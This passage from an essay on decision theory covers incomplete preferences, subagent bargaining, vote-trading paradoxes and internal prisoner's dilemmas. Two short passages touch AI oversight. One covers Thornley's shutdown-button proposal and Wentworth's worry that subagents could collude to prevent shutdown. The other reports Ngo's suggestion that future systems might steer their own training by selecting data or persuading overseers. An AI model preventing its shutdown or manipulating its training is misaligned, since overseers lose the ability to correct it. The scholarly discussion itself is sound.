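The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the same comments that a capable agent with incomplete preferences need not use vetoes. He proposes the *Caprice Rule*, under which the agent rejects any available sequence of trades whose result is worse than another's on at least one of the agent's utility functions and better on none. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

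Under this rule, an agent that holds mushroom and knows it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni will not keep the mushroom, because both utility functions rank pepperoni above mushroom. It will accept anchovy, and may then stop or go on to pepperoni. It avoids the loss without a contract and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Applying the rule to the two changes shows what it gives up. Before the offer arrives, the agent has four plans.

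| Plan | Expected by I | Expected by II |
|---|---|---|
| Reject both changes | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept only change 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Accept only change 2 | −0.5 | 2 |

Thornley's Caprice Rule excludes the plan of rejecting both trades, because accepting both is better for both subagents. It permits the other three plans, but two of them leave one subagent worse off than if nothing had changed, and a subagent with a veto would block those. The rule therefore defends incomplete preferences well, but is less successful at defending the idea that a committee of subagents explains them.

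Following a plan also requires less commitment than a contract. Thornley notes that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow its plan without choosing something it likes less, because the plan only decides between options the agent can't rank. If the plan is to accept either change and change 1 arrives, the agent as a whole has no preference against accepting it, but subagent II does. A real committee would therefore have to hold II to its promise.

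Wentworth's main answer is that agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble and compare it with its other options. If the agent prefers the gamble, it can take it, and if it can't rank the two, neither choice is a mistake. A critic in the discussion thought that one choice could still be a mistake. If an agent can't rank A and B, but B might later lead to an improved version of A, then choosing A will sometimes miss the improvement, while choosing B would never give the agent anything it likes less than A.

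Thornley thinks this standard is too strict because it can require preferences that run in a circle. For example, someone might be unable to compare being an accountant with being a musician, even if the pay in either job changes slightly. By the critic's standard, she must prefer being a musician to a coin toss between a musician's job with slightly lower pay and an accountant's job with slightly higher pay. She must prefer that toss to being an accountant, and being an accountant to a second toss, between an accountant's job with lower pay and a musician's job with higher pay. She must also prefer this second toss to being a musician, which completes the circle.

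Wentworth and Lorell's contract turns mushroom into anchovy in some cases and anchovy into pepperoni in others. An agent that can't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni sees neither change as an improvement, although its overall chances have improved. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the principle that a rational agent must prefer a gamble that gives it better chances of outcomes it prefers. They reject a rival principle, that an agent need not rank a gamble lower if the gamble is guaranteed not to give it an outcome it likes less. If they are right, even an agent with no subagents should want the new chances. The Caprice Rule could also satisfy the principle they defend if it compares whole plans by their chances, so that principle alone doesn't require complete preferences.

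Thornley's broader objection is that an agent has no reason to change its preferences, whether or not it can foresee a later trade. An agent with foresight can plan for the trade with the Caprice Rule, while one without it won't know that it missed anything. The remaining case is a designer with foresight who sets the preferences of an agent without it. Thornley accepts that the designer could gain by completing those preferences, but denies that this shows that advanced agents will complete their own.

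Even the designer may gain nothing. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have let it trade up to a better version of A, and half the time, choosing A would have let it trade up to a better version of B. Its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, so the preference the designer gives it makes no difference to that chance.

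Thornley concedes that an agent that can't rank two options will not object to acquiring a preference between them, since nothing it then does will be worse by its present standards. So even if the agent's incomplete preferences can't be exploited, they may not stay incomplete.

### Whether unranked options imply subagents

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops Thornley's reply more formally. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets an agent follow any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was earlier strictly worse than another such plan. He proves that agents using the rule avoid sure losses and never pass up sure gains, even when they have incomplete preferences and are uncertain about the future.

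He then considers whether repeated choices might force the agent to behave as if it had complete preferences, which he calls *trammelling*. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but that doesn't show that it preferred one to the other. If the agent later discovers options it had never thought of, some choices that used to be arbitrary may no longer be. But Petersen proves that, under certain conditions, if the agent can rank options within groups but not between them, at least one option from each group always remains open to it.

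In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that this only moves the completion of preferences to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had a full ranking. Petersen answers that its later choices don't reveal such a ranking. An agent that chooses B when it could have had an improved A might choose the improved A next time. We could treat B and the improved A as tied, but then we would have to predict that the agent will always choose an improved B over the improved A, and it may not.

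The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley wants to design a useful AI system that doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button. If the system preferred either outcome, it would have a reason to use resources to bring it about, so Thornley proposes that it should be unable to rank them. Wentworth pictures such a system as two subagents, one for outcomes in which somebody presses the button and one for outcomes in which nobody does. These subagents could agree to have the button pressed in some circumstances and to prevent it in others, which is the interference Thornley wants to avoid.

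Petersen replies that his results don't depend on subagents, and that a group with conflicting members is different from a single agent with incomplete preferences. He agrees that if an engineer did build the system out of subagents, collusion between them would be the first major problem. Wentworth expects a single agent to commit to whatever its imagined subagents would have agreed on, but says he has never worked through the mathematics.

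Petersen's argument is stronger on this point. A committee can reproduce the refusals of an agent with incomplete preferences, but it doesn't follow that the agent contains parties who could make a contract or profit from one. The agent might lack a preference because it has not finished thinking, or because it considers the two options too different to compare. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such gaps are common in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to allow for them. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger when the subagents are real, with separate interests and some way to make promises.

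### Agents that remain coalitions

Richard Ngo, who studies how the goals of AI systems might develop, thinks a capable agent could contain real subagents without merging them into one utility function. *Coalitional agency* (2024) considers the prediction that an AI system will simplify its goals as it becomes more intelligent, until it pursues only one. Ngo expects the existing goals to hinder this somewhat. But goals can't stay exactly the same when the agent's concepts change. For example, if a medieval believer mainly wants to get his soul into heaven and later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist, he has to drop that aim or replace it with something like avoiding torture while alive.

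Ngo models this process as bargaining, on three assumptions. First, the agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. Second, one of these goals is to make the others more systematic, and it must bargain with them. Third, outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. On these assumptions, a simple early goal may keep its influence over a much more intelligent agent, because it secured that influence before the other goals grew stronger.

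Ngo himself raises objections to each assumption. Researchers still disagree about whether AI systems understand their own situation, so attributing such understanding to their parts is even more speculative. Ngo thinks it is hard to describe inner conflict in people without attributing such understanding to their parts, but he finds the assumption plausible mainly for large subagents, such as whole worldviews. Bargaining between goals would be pointless if training changed them regardless of what the agent did. He replies that future systems may influence their own training, for example by selecting the data or persuading the people in charge. Nothing outside the agent enforces the agreements, and he hopes that each version of an agent will keep its predecessors' promises so that its successors will keep its own.

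A coalition can also become unwieldy if every subagent has a say in every decision. Ngo compares this to the organisational rot described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the divisions between departments break down. Ngo suggests giving subagents separate areas of responsibility or reorganising them from time to time, though they would have to trust whoever reorganised them.

Lee, Ngo and colleagues formally define a group as *unanimously compositional* if no member expects to lose by joining it. This in effect gives each member a veto over joining, but not over each later decision.

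In 2025 Ngo proposed that subagents should bargain over a method of making decisions, because they can't foresee every choice they will face. Suppose that after I and II have made their deal over the two changes, an unexpected third change appears, worth +4 to I and −3 to II. If they agreed only to accept the two changes they foresaw, II will veto it. If they merged into a single utility function with equal weights, the agent will accept it, because 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. With a weight of 0.4 on I, the agent will refuse it, because 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2. Either weighting is consistent with the original deal, so II should be wary of agreeing to a permanent merger just to obtain the 1.5 it expects from that deal.

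Ngo gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities either gives all the cake to one of them or scores every division the same. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have reason to back out. Ngo prefers procedures in which each member does best by being honest, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose. He suggests that an agent's subagents could use markets to combine their predictions, auctions to select plans, and votes to decide what to value. For the votes, he favours Newberry and Ord's lottery, although he acknowledges that it rewards subagents for starting with extreme demands.

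He regards this design as tentative, and it is partly a bet that the same principles govern agents of every size. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, he says evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve research on AI. But defenders of a single utility function have a good reply to the cake example. If Alice values every slice equally, she should accept a rule that gives all the cake to whichever of the two is cheaper to supply, as long as she expects to get more cake on average. Ngo answers that such a rule would tempt both to misreport their costs, and that whoever learned they would get no more cake would want to abandon the agreement.

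## Whether trading votes leaves the agent better off

When an agent has only two subagents, both expect to gain from any trade they agree to. With three or more, a trade may benefit the traders but harm the others, as it harmed the saving subagent when the other two traded votes on the trip and the course.

Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, give an example with five voters, who could equally be subagents with one vote each. They decide each of two proposals separately by simple majority. The table shows what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes.

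| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +2 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| Both | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +3 |

Without trading, both proposals pass by three votes to two. Voters 3 and 4 would rather see both fail, so voter 3 gives up its vote on B in exchange for voter 4's vote on A. Both proposals then fail and everyone gets 0. The two traders each gain 1, while voters 1 and 2 each lose 1 and voter 5 loses 3. But voters 1 and 2 can then gain from a trade of their own, which makes both proposals pass again. After that, no trade benefits everyone involved in it, and all five voters have the same payoffs as before any trading.

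### The paradox of vote trading

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that vote trading generally improves results because it lets voters express how much they care about each issue. Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* describes how this challenged the traditional view of such deals as devious. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), Riker and Brams tried to reconcile the two views. They agreed that traders benefit, but showed that when everybody trades, everybody can end up worse off.

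We can construct a case of this kind with three subagents, each with one vote, and six bills.

| Bill | I | II | III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| 6 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| All six | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Without trades, every bill fails by two votes to one and each subagent gets 0. Subagents I and II can agree to vote for each other's bills, 1 and 2, in which case each gains 1 and III loses 4. II and III can make the same deal on bills 3 and 4, and I and III can make it on bills 5 and 6. If all three pairs trade, each subagent gains 1 from each of its own two trades and loses 4 from the trade between the other two, for a total of −2.

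No subagent can escape this by refusing to trade. If subagent I stays out while II and III trade, it gets −4, which is worse than −2. All three would have to agree not to trade, and each pair would still be tempted to break that agreement.

Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society but systematic trading may not be. Judging whether a single trade is good overall requires weighing the traders' gains against everyone else's losses. This is impossible if the subagents have no common scale, although they can all still recognise that −2 is worse than 0.

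The paradox doesn't depend on majority rule. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that it can occur under unanimity too, although under that rule the voter left out of a trade benefits from it. It can also occur under proportional chances voting. In the six-bill example, the three trades raise each bill's chance of passing from one third to two thirds. Each trade raises both traders' expected payoffs by 1/3, but the three together lower every subagent's expected payoff from −2/3 to −4/3.

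The false lottery in the moral parliament makes the damage greater. If three theories with equal credence make these trades, their delegates each expect −4/3, but all six bills pass in the real count and each theory gets −2. If all three instead agreed to vote against every bill, each would get 0 whether the lottery or the real count decided.

### Where trading stops

Casella and Palfrey call an allocation of votes *stable* if no group of voters could make a trade that benefits every member. They assume that voters are short-sighted and judge each trade by what would happen if voting took place immediately afterwards. They also assume that a voter's preference on one proposal doesn't depend on whether another passes.

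Their first theorem is that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation, no matter how many voters and proposals there are or how many votes each voter starts with. The proof scores each voter by multiplying the number of votes it holds on each proposal by how much it cares about that proposal, then adding the results. In their five-voter example, each trader's score rises from 3 to 4 when it trades. No score can exceed 15, the score of a voter holding all five votes on both proposals, so trades that raise scores can't continue forever.

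Some trades lower a trader's score, which makes cycles possible. In another of their examples, seven voters face four proposals that would all pass by one vote. Four of the voters would each get −1, so they make a joint trade that defeats all four proposals and gives each of them 0. Two of them then reverse their part of the trade, which raises their payoffs to 1 and lowers those of the other two to −2. When the other two reverse theirs, all four are back at −1 and can start again.

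Casella and Palfrey prove that either of two conditions rules out endless cycles. If every beneficial trade has some chance of being the next one, trading reaches a stable allocation with probability one. If only pairs can trade, and they exchange no more votes than they need to change the outcome, every sequence of trades eventually stops.

In the six-bill example, once all three pairs have traded, no pair can gain by trading again, yet everyone would prefer to undo the trades. Casella and Palfrey show that this can't happen at a stable allocation when groups of any size can trade. If an alternative made someone better off without making anyone worse off, all the voters together could trade to reach it. A stable outcome is therefore *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no such alternative exists.

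Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. If only I and II trade in the six-bill example, they each get 1 and III gets −4. This outcome is bad for III, but it is Pareto optimal because no other combination of bills would make one subagent better off without making another worse off.

### Trading and the majority's choice

A stronger test is whether trading leads to the *Condorcet winner*, the combination of decisions that a majority prefers to every other combination. A Condorcet winner may not exist. If one does, and each voter starts with one vote on each proposal, it must be the result that majority rule would produce without trading.

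With three voters, trading can't displace a Condorcet winner, because any two traders are a majority. With two proposals, trading always leads to a single outcome, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists. If trading changes the result, a majority prefers the new one. But with more voters and more proposals, trading can lead away from the Condorcet winner. Casella and Palfrey describe five voters who face proposals A, B and C. The Condorcet winner is to pass all three, but after three trades only A passes, and no group can agree on another trade.

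Earlier theorists disagreed about how trading relates to majority cycles, in which every outcome loses to some other outcome in a majority vote. Tullock thought logrolling would eliminate these cycles. Several later writers argued the reverse, and Koehler, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, claimed to prove that vote trading and cycles require the same preferences. Miller attributes part of the dispute to loose terminology. He uses "logrolling" for deals by a majority that can impose a result and "vote trading" for deals by voters who may be too few to do so. He connects only logrolling with cycles.

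The two coincide when there are three voters, as in the example of the trip and the course. Two of the three subagents prefer doing both to doing neither, two prefer doing neither to taking only the trip, and two prefer taking only the trip to doing both. A majority therefore prefers the trade's result to the result without trading, but a different majority prefers another result to the trade's.

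Failing to reach a Condorcet winner may not matter much for a single agent. If 55% of the delegates represent one moral theory, their favourite combination of decisions beats every other by majority vote, even if they barely care about some of those decisions and the other delegates care a great deal. Vote trading in a moral parliament was meant to avoid that result.

### What changes if traders look ahead

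Casella and Palfrey leave the study of traders with foresight to later work. In their five-voter example, foresight could prevent a pointless trade. Voters 3 and 4 would have no reason to trade, because they would know that voters 1 and 2 would respond by restoring the original result.

Foresight is less helpful in the six-bill example. If subagent I expects the others to trade with each other whatever it does, it still does better by trading with both of them. It has a reason to refuse only if its refusal would lead the others to refuse too. Foresight might also keep voters from ever reaching a stable allocation, even if they trade only in pairs. Casella and Palfrey (2015) attribute this suggestion to the political scientist John Ferejohn in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Decentralized Matching Algorithm*.

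The same working paper reports a laboratory experiment with committees of five. Each participant received a value for each proposal and could trade votes in pairs. One version had two proposals, and the other two versions had three proposals with different sets of values. All three versions had a Condorcet winner, but the short-sighted model predicted that trading would lead to it in only two.

In every version, at least two-thirds of the final allocations were stable. The model predicted the trades leading to them less well. A large share of trades didn't immediately improve the traders' results, but gave them more votes on the issues they cared about most. These trades sometimes strengthened the side that was already winning, making the outcome harder for later trades to change. Final results therefore stayed closer to the result without trading than the model predicted.

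In their later paper, Casella and Palfrey suggest that participants may have been hoarding votes to protect themselves against other people's trades. Hoarding would make more sense under proportional chances voting, where an extra vote on an important issue is immediately valuable if it comes from someone on the other side, whether or not it changes which side has a majority.

### When trades raise total welfare

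Jones asks how often a trade increases the sum of everyone's utilities, his measure of benefit to the group. In his model, each voter has a utility between −1 and 1 on each of two issues. Voters know how utilities are distributed but not what their trading partners want. Most of his examples use a committee of eleven.

If every combination of utilities is equally likely, voters will offer to exchange a vote on the issue they care about less for one on the issue they care about more. Only one in nine of these trades raises the group's expected total utility, because the voter's stakes on the two issues must differ by more than 2/3. A trade can change the result on an issue only if the winning side is ahead by one vote, so the change disappoints one more voter than it pleases. The trader's own gain must be large enough to make up for this on both issues.

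The proportion of beneficial trades depends heavily on how much voters care.

| Preferences | Trades that benefit the group |
|---|---|
| All utilities equally likely | 11% |
| Most voters nearly indifferent | 24.5% |
| Most voters passionate | None |
| Passionate opponents, nearly indifferent supporters | About 95% |
| US survey responses on two issues | 38.5% |

The fourth row is the clearest exception to the general pattern. When supporters of a proposal hardly care and opponents care strongly, overriding a narrow majority in favour usually raises the total. Jones designed this case to make trading attractive. The benefit shrinks when all voters can trade, because each trade is then less likely to affect the result.

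The last row uses answers from the American National Election Survey about government regulation and action on economic inequality. Jones estimated how preferences on these issues are distributed and calculated which trades members of a hypothetical committee would offer. The survey makes the preferences more realistic, but the respondents didn't trade votes. Jones also found that the trades most valuable to the traders tend to be the most valuable to the group, so voters could do less harm by trading only when they have a lot to gain.

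### Which assumptions fit a single agent

Casella and Palfrey's results use only each voter's ranking of the possible outcomes, so they don't require a common scale for comparing subagents' preferences. Their theorems on stability and Pareto optimality also allow voters to start with different numbers of votes, as moral theories do when the agent's credences in them are unequal. The guarantee of Pareto optimality requires a deal among all the voters, which is easier to imagine among a few moral theories in one person's head than in a large assembly.

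Other assumptions fit subagents less well. A moral theory's view of one decision may depend on how another is decided, as in the example of declaring cows to be people and banning the eating of people. Casella and Palfrey also treat votes as physical ballots, so a voter who has traded one away can't take it back. A subagent has no ballot to hand over and may only be able to promise how it will vote.

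Jones's results are harder to apply. The parts of a person may know one another's preferences, and they don't meet as random strangers. More importantly, his measure of welfare requires a common scale. A modeller who has one can calculate the weighted sum directly and doesn't need to let subagents trade. His figures are therefore better evidence about committees than about individuals. But his explanation of the harm also applies to individuals, since a trade that overturns a majority decision can affect many subagents who had no part in it.

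### A cycle among three theories

Keeping each decision separate would avoid trades but create other problems, as Newberry and Ord show using three theories that each have a third of the delegates.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Theories 1 and 3 vote for A over B, theories 1 and 2 vote for B over C, and theories 2 and 3 vote for C over A. The parliament therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although none of the theories has circular preferences.

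The order of the choices determines which option the person ends up with. If she first chooses between A and B and then compares the winner with C, she ends up with C. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if she starts with C and A, she ends up with B.

The cycle also exposes her to a money pump, like any agent with circular preferences. If all three theories value money a little, two-thirds of the delegates will approve each paid exchange, although completing the cycle leaves her worse off according to every theory.

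A participant in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* used the same cycle to argue that delegates should negotiate before they know which choice the person will face.

### Separate decisions or one lifelong decision

Deciding proposals separately can lead to a bad result even without a cycle. Suppose three equally credible theories vote on three proposals, each worth +1 to two theories and −5 to the third, and each theory loses from exactly one proposal. If the parliament considers the proposals one at a time, all of them pass by two to one. Each theory then gets 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, so every theory would rather have rejected all three.

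Newberry and Ord say such failures occur because a theory's influence on a decision depends only on the person's credence in it. If the parliament treats each decision separately, a theory's delegates can't give way on an issue that is minor under their theory in return for getting their way on one that is important. Jenny's two choices had the same problem on a smaller scale.

Combining some of the decisions can help some theories but leave others worse off. Suppose the parliament considers the first two proposals together and the third on its own. Two of the theories would each gain 1 from one of the first two proposals and lose 5 from the other, for a total of −4, so they reject the pair. They then pass the third proposal, which gives them 1 each. The remaining theory gets −5, which is worse than it would get if the parliament made all three decisions separately.

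All three theories do best when every decision is combined and the delegates expect a lottery. Each theory's favourite plan is to reject only the proposal that harms it, which gives it 2 and the others −4 each. If all the delegates vote for their theories' favourites, each theory expects (2 − 4 − 4)/3 = −2. Rejecting everything gives each theory 0, so all the delegates have reason to agree to it. Two delegates could instead support the plan that gives their theories 1 each, but the third would vote for its own theory's favourite, and the two theories would each expect (1 + 1 − 4)/3 = −2/3. The lottery therefore makes excluding the third theory worse for the other two than including it.

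Newberry and Ord say the problem disappears if the parliament makes one decision about the person's whole life. But thirty yes-or-no choices already have more than a billion possible combinations, and a life contains far more choices, many of them impossible to foresee. A decision broad enough to prevent the problem is therefore too complicated to guide anyone, while narrower decisions can combine into a plan that is worse than another available plan by every theory's standards. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to set the agenda, which makes the parliament usable but doesn't guarantee that the person will avoid such a plan.

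### Overstated preferences

Everyone in the six-bill example knew what the others wanted. Trading is riskier when subagents can misrepresent their preferences. Jones observes that voters who must state their preferences have an incentive to lie to make themselves more attractive as trading partners. Voters can also get better terms by exaggerating how much they would lose by making a concession.

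In the example of two bills and two subagents with 60 and 40 votes, the Nash formula, with the lottery as the disagreement point, had subagent II give up its 40 votes on bill 1 for 60 votes on bill 2, and each subagent got a payoff of 3. If subagent I pretends that bill 2 would reduce its payoff by 3, when it would really reduce it by 1, the formula gives II only about 27 votes on bill 2. Subagent I's true expected payoff then rises to about 3.3, and II's falls to about 1.7.

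If both subagents exaggerate, they can prevent the deal. Suppose each claims that the bill it opposes matters as much as the one it wants, so that its figures are +4 and −4. No trade can benefit both according to these figures, so if they act on them, they keep the original lottery and get 2 and 1, although an honest deal would have given them 3 each.

### Selling every vote but one

The *Polymath* commenter would have each delegate under a lottery sell every vote except those on its top issue. The commenter predicts that, in a large parliament with many issues, the delegates who care most about an issue would decide it, much as single-issue lobbies push their causes through a legislature.

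This assumes that votes always trade one for one. If many delegates have the same top issue, votes on it will be scarce, and each should trade for more votes on other issues. Suppose a delegate values winning one issue at 5 and another at 4, and can exchange one vote on the first for two on the second. If each vote adds the same amount to the chance of winning, the delegate gains 2 × 4 = 8 for every 5 it gives up, so it should trade away its vote on its top issue. Which votes a delegate should trade away depends on how much it cares about each issue relative to the exchange rate for votes on it.

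Even at the right prices, a delegate selling a vote considers only its own loss, not the losses of others who were relying on that vote. The lottery version of the six-bill example shows that such sales can leave everyone worse off.

### Whether a modeller can require honesty

Since the delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, the modeller can make them honest. This is a good answer to exaggeration when a person is working out what her moral theories would agree to, because she can use the theories' actual preferences in her calculation. But she has to know what those preferences are. One participant in the *Polymath* discussion wants to give some delegates to intuitive judgment because no explicit moral theory seems very convincing. If the person doesn't know how her intuitions will respond, she can't specify those delegates' preferences in advance.

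Honesty also doesn't rule out threats. A delegate that is indifferent to a bill can truthfully say so and still announce that it will oppose the bill unless others give it something in return for its support. If it mildly favours the bill, carrying out the threat would leave it worse off, so delegates who know its preferences may refuse, expecting it to back down. They can't expect that if it can bind itself to the threat. A modeller who allows binding promises so that delegates can trade must therefore separately forbid binding threats.

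Honesty does not solve the paradox of vote trading either, since no subagent in the six-bill example had to lie. To solve it, the modeller would also have to let all three subagents negotiate together and prevent any two from making a separate deal afterwards.

Requiring honesty is harder when the subagents are real modules. An engineer can remove a module's opportunity to vote tactically, as Ecoffet and Lehman did with variance voting, but still has to choose a rule for turning its preferences into votes, and that rule may be flawed.

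## Whether one part can hold another to a deal

Subagents that never lie about their preferences may still break their promises. In the example of two bills under a two-thirds threshold, subagents I and II each get 3 if they support each other's bills and 0 if they don't. Suppose the agent votes on bill 1 first. Subagent II supports it as agreed, so subagent I gains 4 and subagent II loses 1. When bill 2 comes up, subagent I would only lose 1 by keeping its promise, so it votes against the bill. Subagent I ends up with 4 and subagent II with −1. If subagent II foresees this, it will vote against bill 1, and both will get 0.

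A longer agenda doesn't help if both subagents know which vote is last. The one that owes the last favour has no reason to do it, so the other has no reason to do the favour before that, and so on back to the first vote. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* adds that delegates would bargain over the order of bills on the agenda.

### Ways to make a promise hold

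That participant's solution is to hold all the votes at the same time. Neither subagent can then wait to see how the other votes, but both are still tempted to cheat. The table gives the payoffs for I and II.

| | II keeps the deal | II breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| I keeps the deal | (3, 3) | (−1, 4) |
| I breaks the deal | (4, −1) | (0, 0) |

Each subagent gets 1 more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, but each does better when both keep it than when both break it. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other.

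Combining the bills into one motion works better. If the agent can only pass both or neither, a subagent that votes against the other's bill also defeats its own. Under the two-thirds threshold, this works even if each subagent can propose its own bill separately, because neither can pass anything alone. Under proportional chances voting, the agenda has to exclude the separate bills. Otherwise, as with other compromises under that rule, each subagent gains by voting for its own favourite once the other has committed its votes to the combined motion.

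Another suggestion in the *Polymath* discussion is to hold only one of the votes, chosen at random. Neither vote then comes first, but if bill 2 is chosen, subagent I has received nothing and has every reason to vote against it, so the deal would have to bind both subagents before the draw.

Selling votes outright avoids the need for promises. Before any voting, II could transfer 7 of its votes on bill 1 to I in exchange for 27 of I's votes on bill 2. Each would then hold 67 votes on its own bill and could pass it regardless of what the other did or which bill came first. A *Polymath* participant considers such sales the easiest way to get the effect of enforceable contracts, since the seller can't take back a vote it has transferred. But something has to track who owns which votes. In a computer program, the code that counts the votes can easily record their owners too, but a person has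 no obvious equivalent. A sale also gives away more than a promise does, because if bill 2 changes before the vote, II can use its 27 extra votes on the new version, even if I would never have agreed to support it.

A stranger proposal is for delegates to trade changes in their preferences. Subagent I would come to slightly favour bill 2 and subagent II would come to slightly favour bill 1, so each would want to vote as agreed. Both would return to their original preferences after the vote. The participant who proposes this worries that changing one preference would probably affect others too. The trade also brings back the problem of order, because if subagent II changes first, subagent I can refuse to change. Another participant objects that such devices imitate human politics without making the model clearer.

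Repeated trading can give subagents a reason to keep promises without a separate enforcement mechanism. Suppose the same two bills come up in every session, and each session has a probability *δ* of being followed by another. If either subagent breaks a deal, they never trade again. Subagent I can save 1 by voting against bill 2 today, but it then loses 3 in every later session. The expected number of later sessions is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so subagent I should keep its promise if 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 1, that is, if *δ* is at least 1/4.

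The parts of one agent are well placed to deal repeatedly, since none of them can leave. But the method works best for small, regular favours. If keeping one particular promise meant a loss of 10 for I instead of 1, *δ* would have to be at least 10/13, or about 77%. A moral theory that wants help with one important decision may have to offer a long series of small favours in return. It will be reluctant to do them first, and may have little reason to do them after it has won the decision.

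Finally, the agent as a whole could enforce deals. The modeller of an imaginary parliament can stipulate this, but if an agent does whatever its subagents vote for, they also decide whether it enforces a deal. If they settle questions of procedure by simple majority, subagent I can use its 60 votes to cancel its own promise. Deals are safer if they stay in force by default and cancelling one takes two-thirds of the votes, because subagent I would then need subagent II's consent. Even so, the agent needs some way to follow this rule when the larger subagent would prefer to ignore it.

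### Internal prisoner's dilemmas

If the parts of a person face the same temptation to break deals, she may end up with something none of them wanted. Kavka proposed in 1991 that this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes his example of a hungry person who can buy chocolate gelato, orange sherbet, a granola bar or nothing. Her health-conscious side, Arnold, ranks the granola bar first, followed by sherbet, nothing and gelato. Her taste-conscious side, Eppie, ranks gelato first, followed by sherbet, nothing and the granola bar. Each can insist on its favourite or accept a compromise.

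| | Eppie compromises | Eppie insists |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold compromises | Sherbet | Gelato |
| Arnold insists | Granola bar | Nothing |

If Eppie compromises, Arnold does better by insisting, because it gets the granola bar instead of sherbet. If Eppie insists, Arnold still does better by insisting, because it prefers nothing to gelato. The same reasoning applies to Eppie, so both insist and the person buys nothing, although both would have preferred sherbet. A weighted sum could have avoided this. If each side scores its options from 3 down to 0 in order of preference, sherbet has the highest total, 4, and buying nothing has the lowest, 2.

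Kavka thinks people sometimes choose this way. When they do, their choices depend on how their inner conflicts work as well as on what they value. An observer who inferred the person's values from her purchases would wrongly conclude that she preferred going hungry to eating sherbet.

Moreh (1993), in *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?*, questioned the idea, and Kavka (1993), in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*, defended it. A central difficulty for any such model is whether a person's parts can choose independently. In the original story, the police hold the prisoners in separate cells, but Arnold and Eppie share a brain, a memory and a body. If a single process decides whether each of them insists, it is choosing among four snacks and has no reason to choose the worst compromise.

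The parts could also be separate but tend to choose alike, perhaps because the same tiredness or bad mood affects both. A similar question is whether someone should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact replica of herself, who will do whatever she does. In the deal over the two bills, let *p* be the probability that II does the same as I. If I treats its own choice as evidence of what II will do, it expects 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 from keeping the deal and 4(1 − *p*) from breaking it. Keeping the deal is better if *p* is greater than 5/8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection that I's choice doesn't cause II's, so I gains 1 by breaking the deal whatever II does. Philosophers remain divided. On either view, the dilemma arises only if the parts are somewhat independent.

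Whether one part of an agent can exploit another is easiest to establish in an artificial system. The voting modules that Ecoffet and Lehman trained had separate networks and separate rewards, so one could learn to exploit another. It is harder to establish in a person, because someone who leaves a shop without buying anything may have had an internal prisoner's dilemma, but may also have been unable to decide or have stopped feeling hungry.

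Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple Utility Concepts*, see a different advantage in Kavka's account. Economists who say that people pursue several values have trouble explaining how anyone chooses when the values conflict. If they weight the values and add them up, they have put everything on one scale after all. A game between subagents produces a choice without a common scale, because each subagent only needs to rank the outcomes for itself.

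Musialik and Musialik's main criticism is that Kavka assumes the payoffs. In the snack example, the dilemma exists only because the person gets nothing when both sides insist. If she bought gelato in that case, Eppie could always get its favourite by insisting, and there would be no outcome that both sides preferred. Musialik and Musialik suggest deriving the payoffs from what each subagent chooses. The person consumes everything that any of her subagents buys, so each subagent should evaluate the whole combination. For example, if Arnold chose her lunch and Eppie her dessert, each should evaluate the full meal.

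*The inner struggle* (Peterson 2015) uses subagents to reinterpret prisoner's dilemmas between different people. Two strangers who will never meet again seem to have no reason to cooperate. But if the same subagents decide how a person treats each stranger, they are playing a repeated game with one another, in which cooperation can be stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this idea as more suggestive for companies and governments than for individuals, because outsiders can often see their internal disputes.

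### Bargaining between present and future selves

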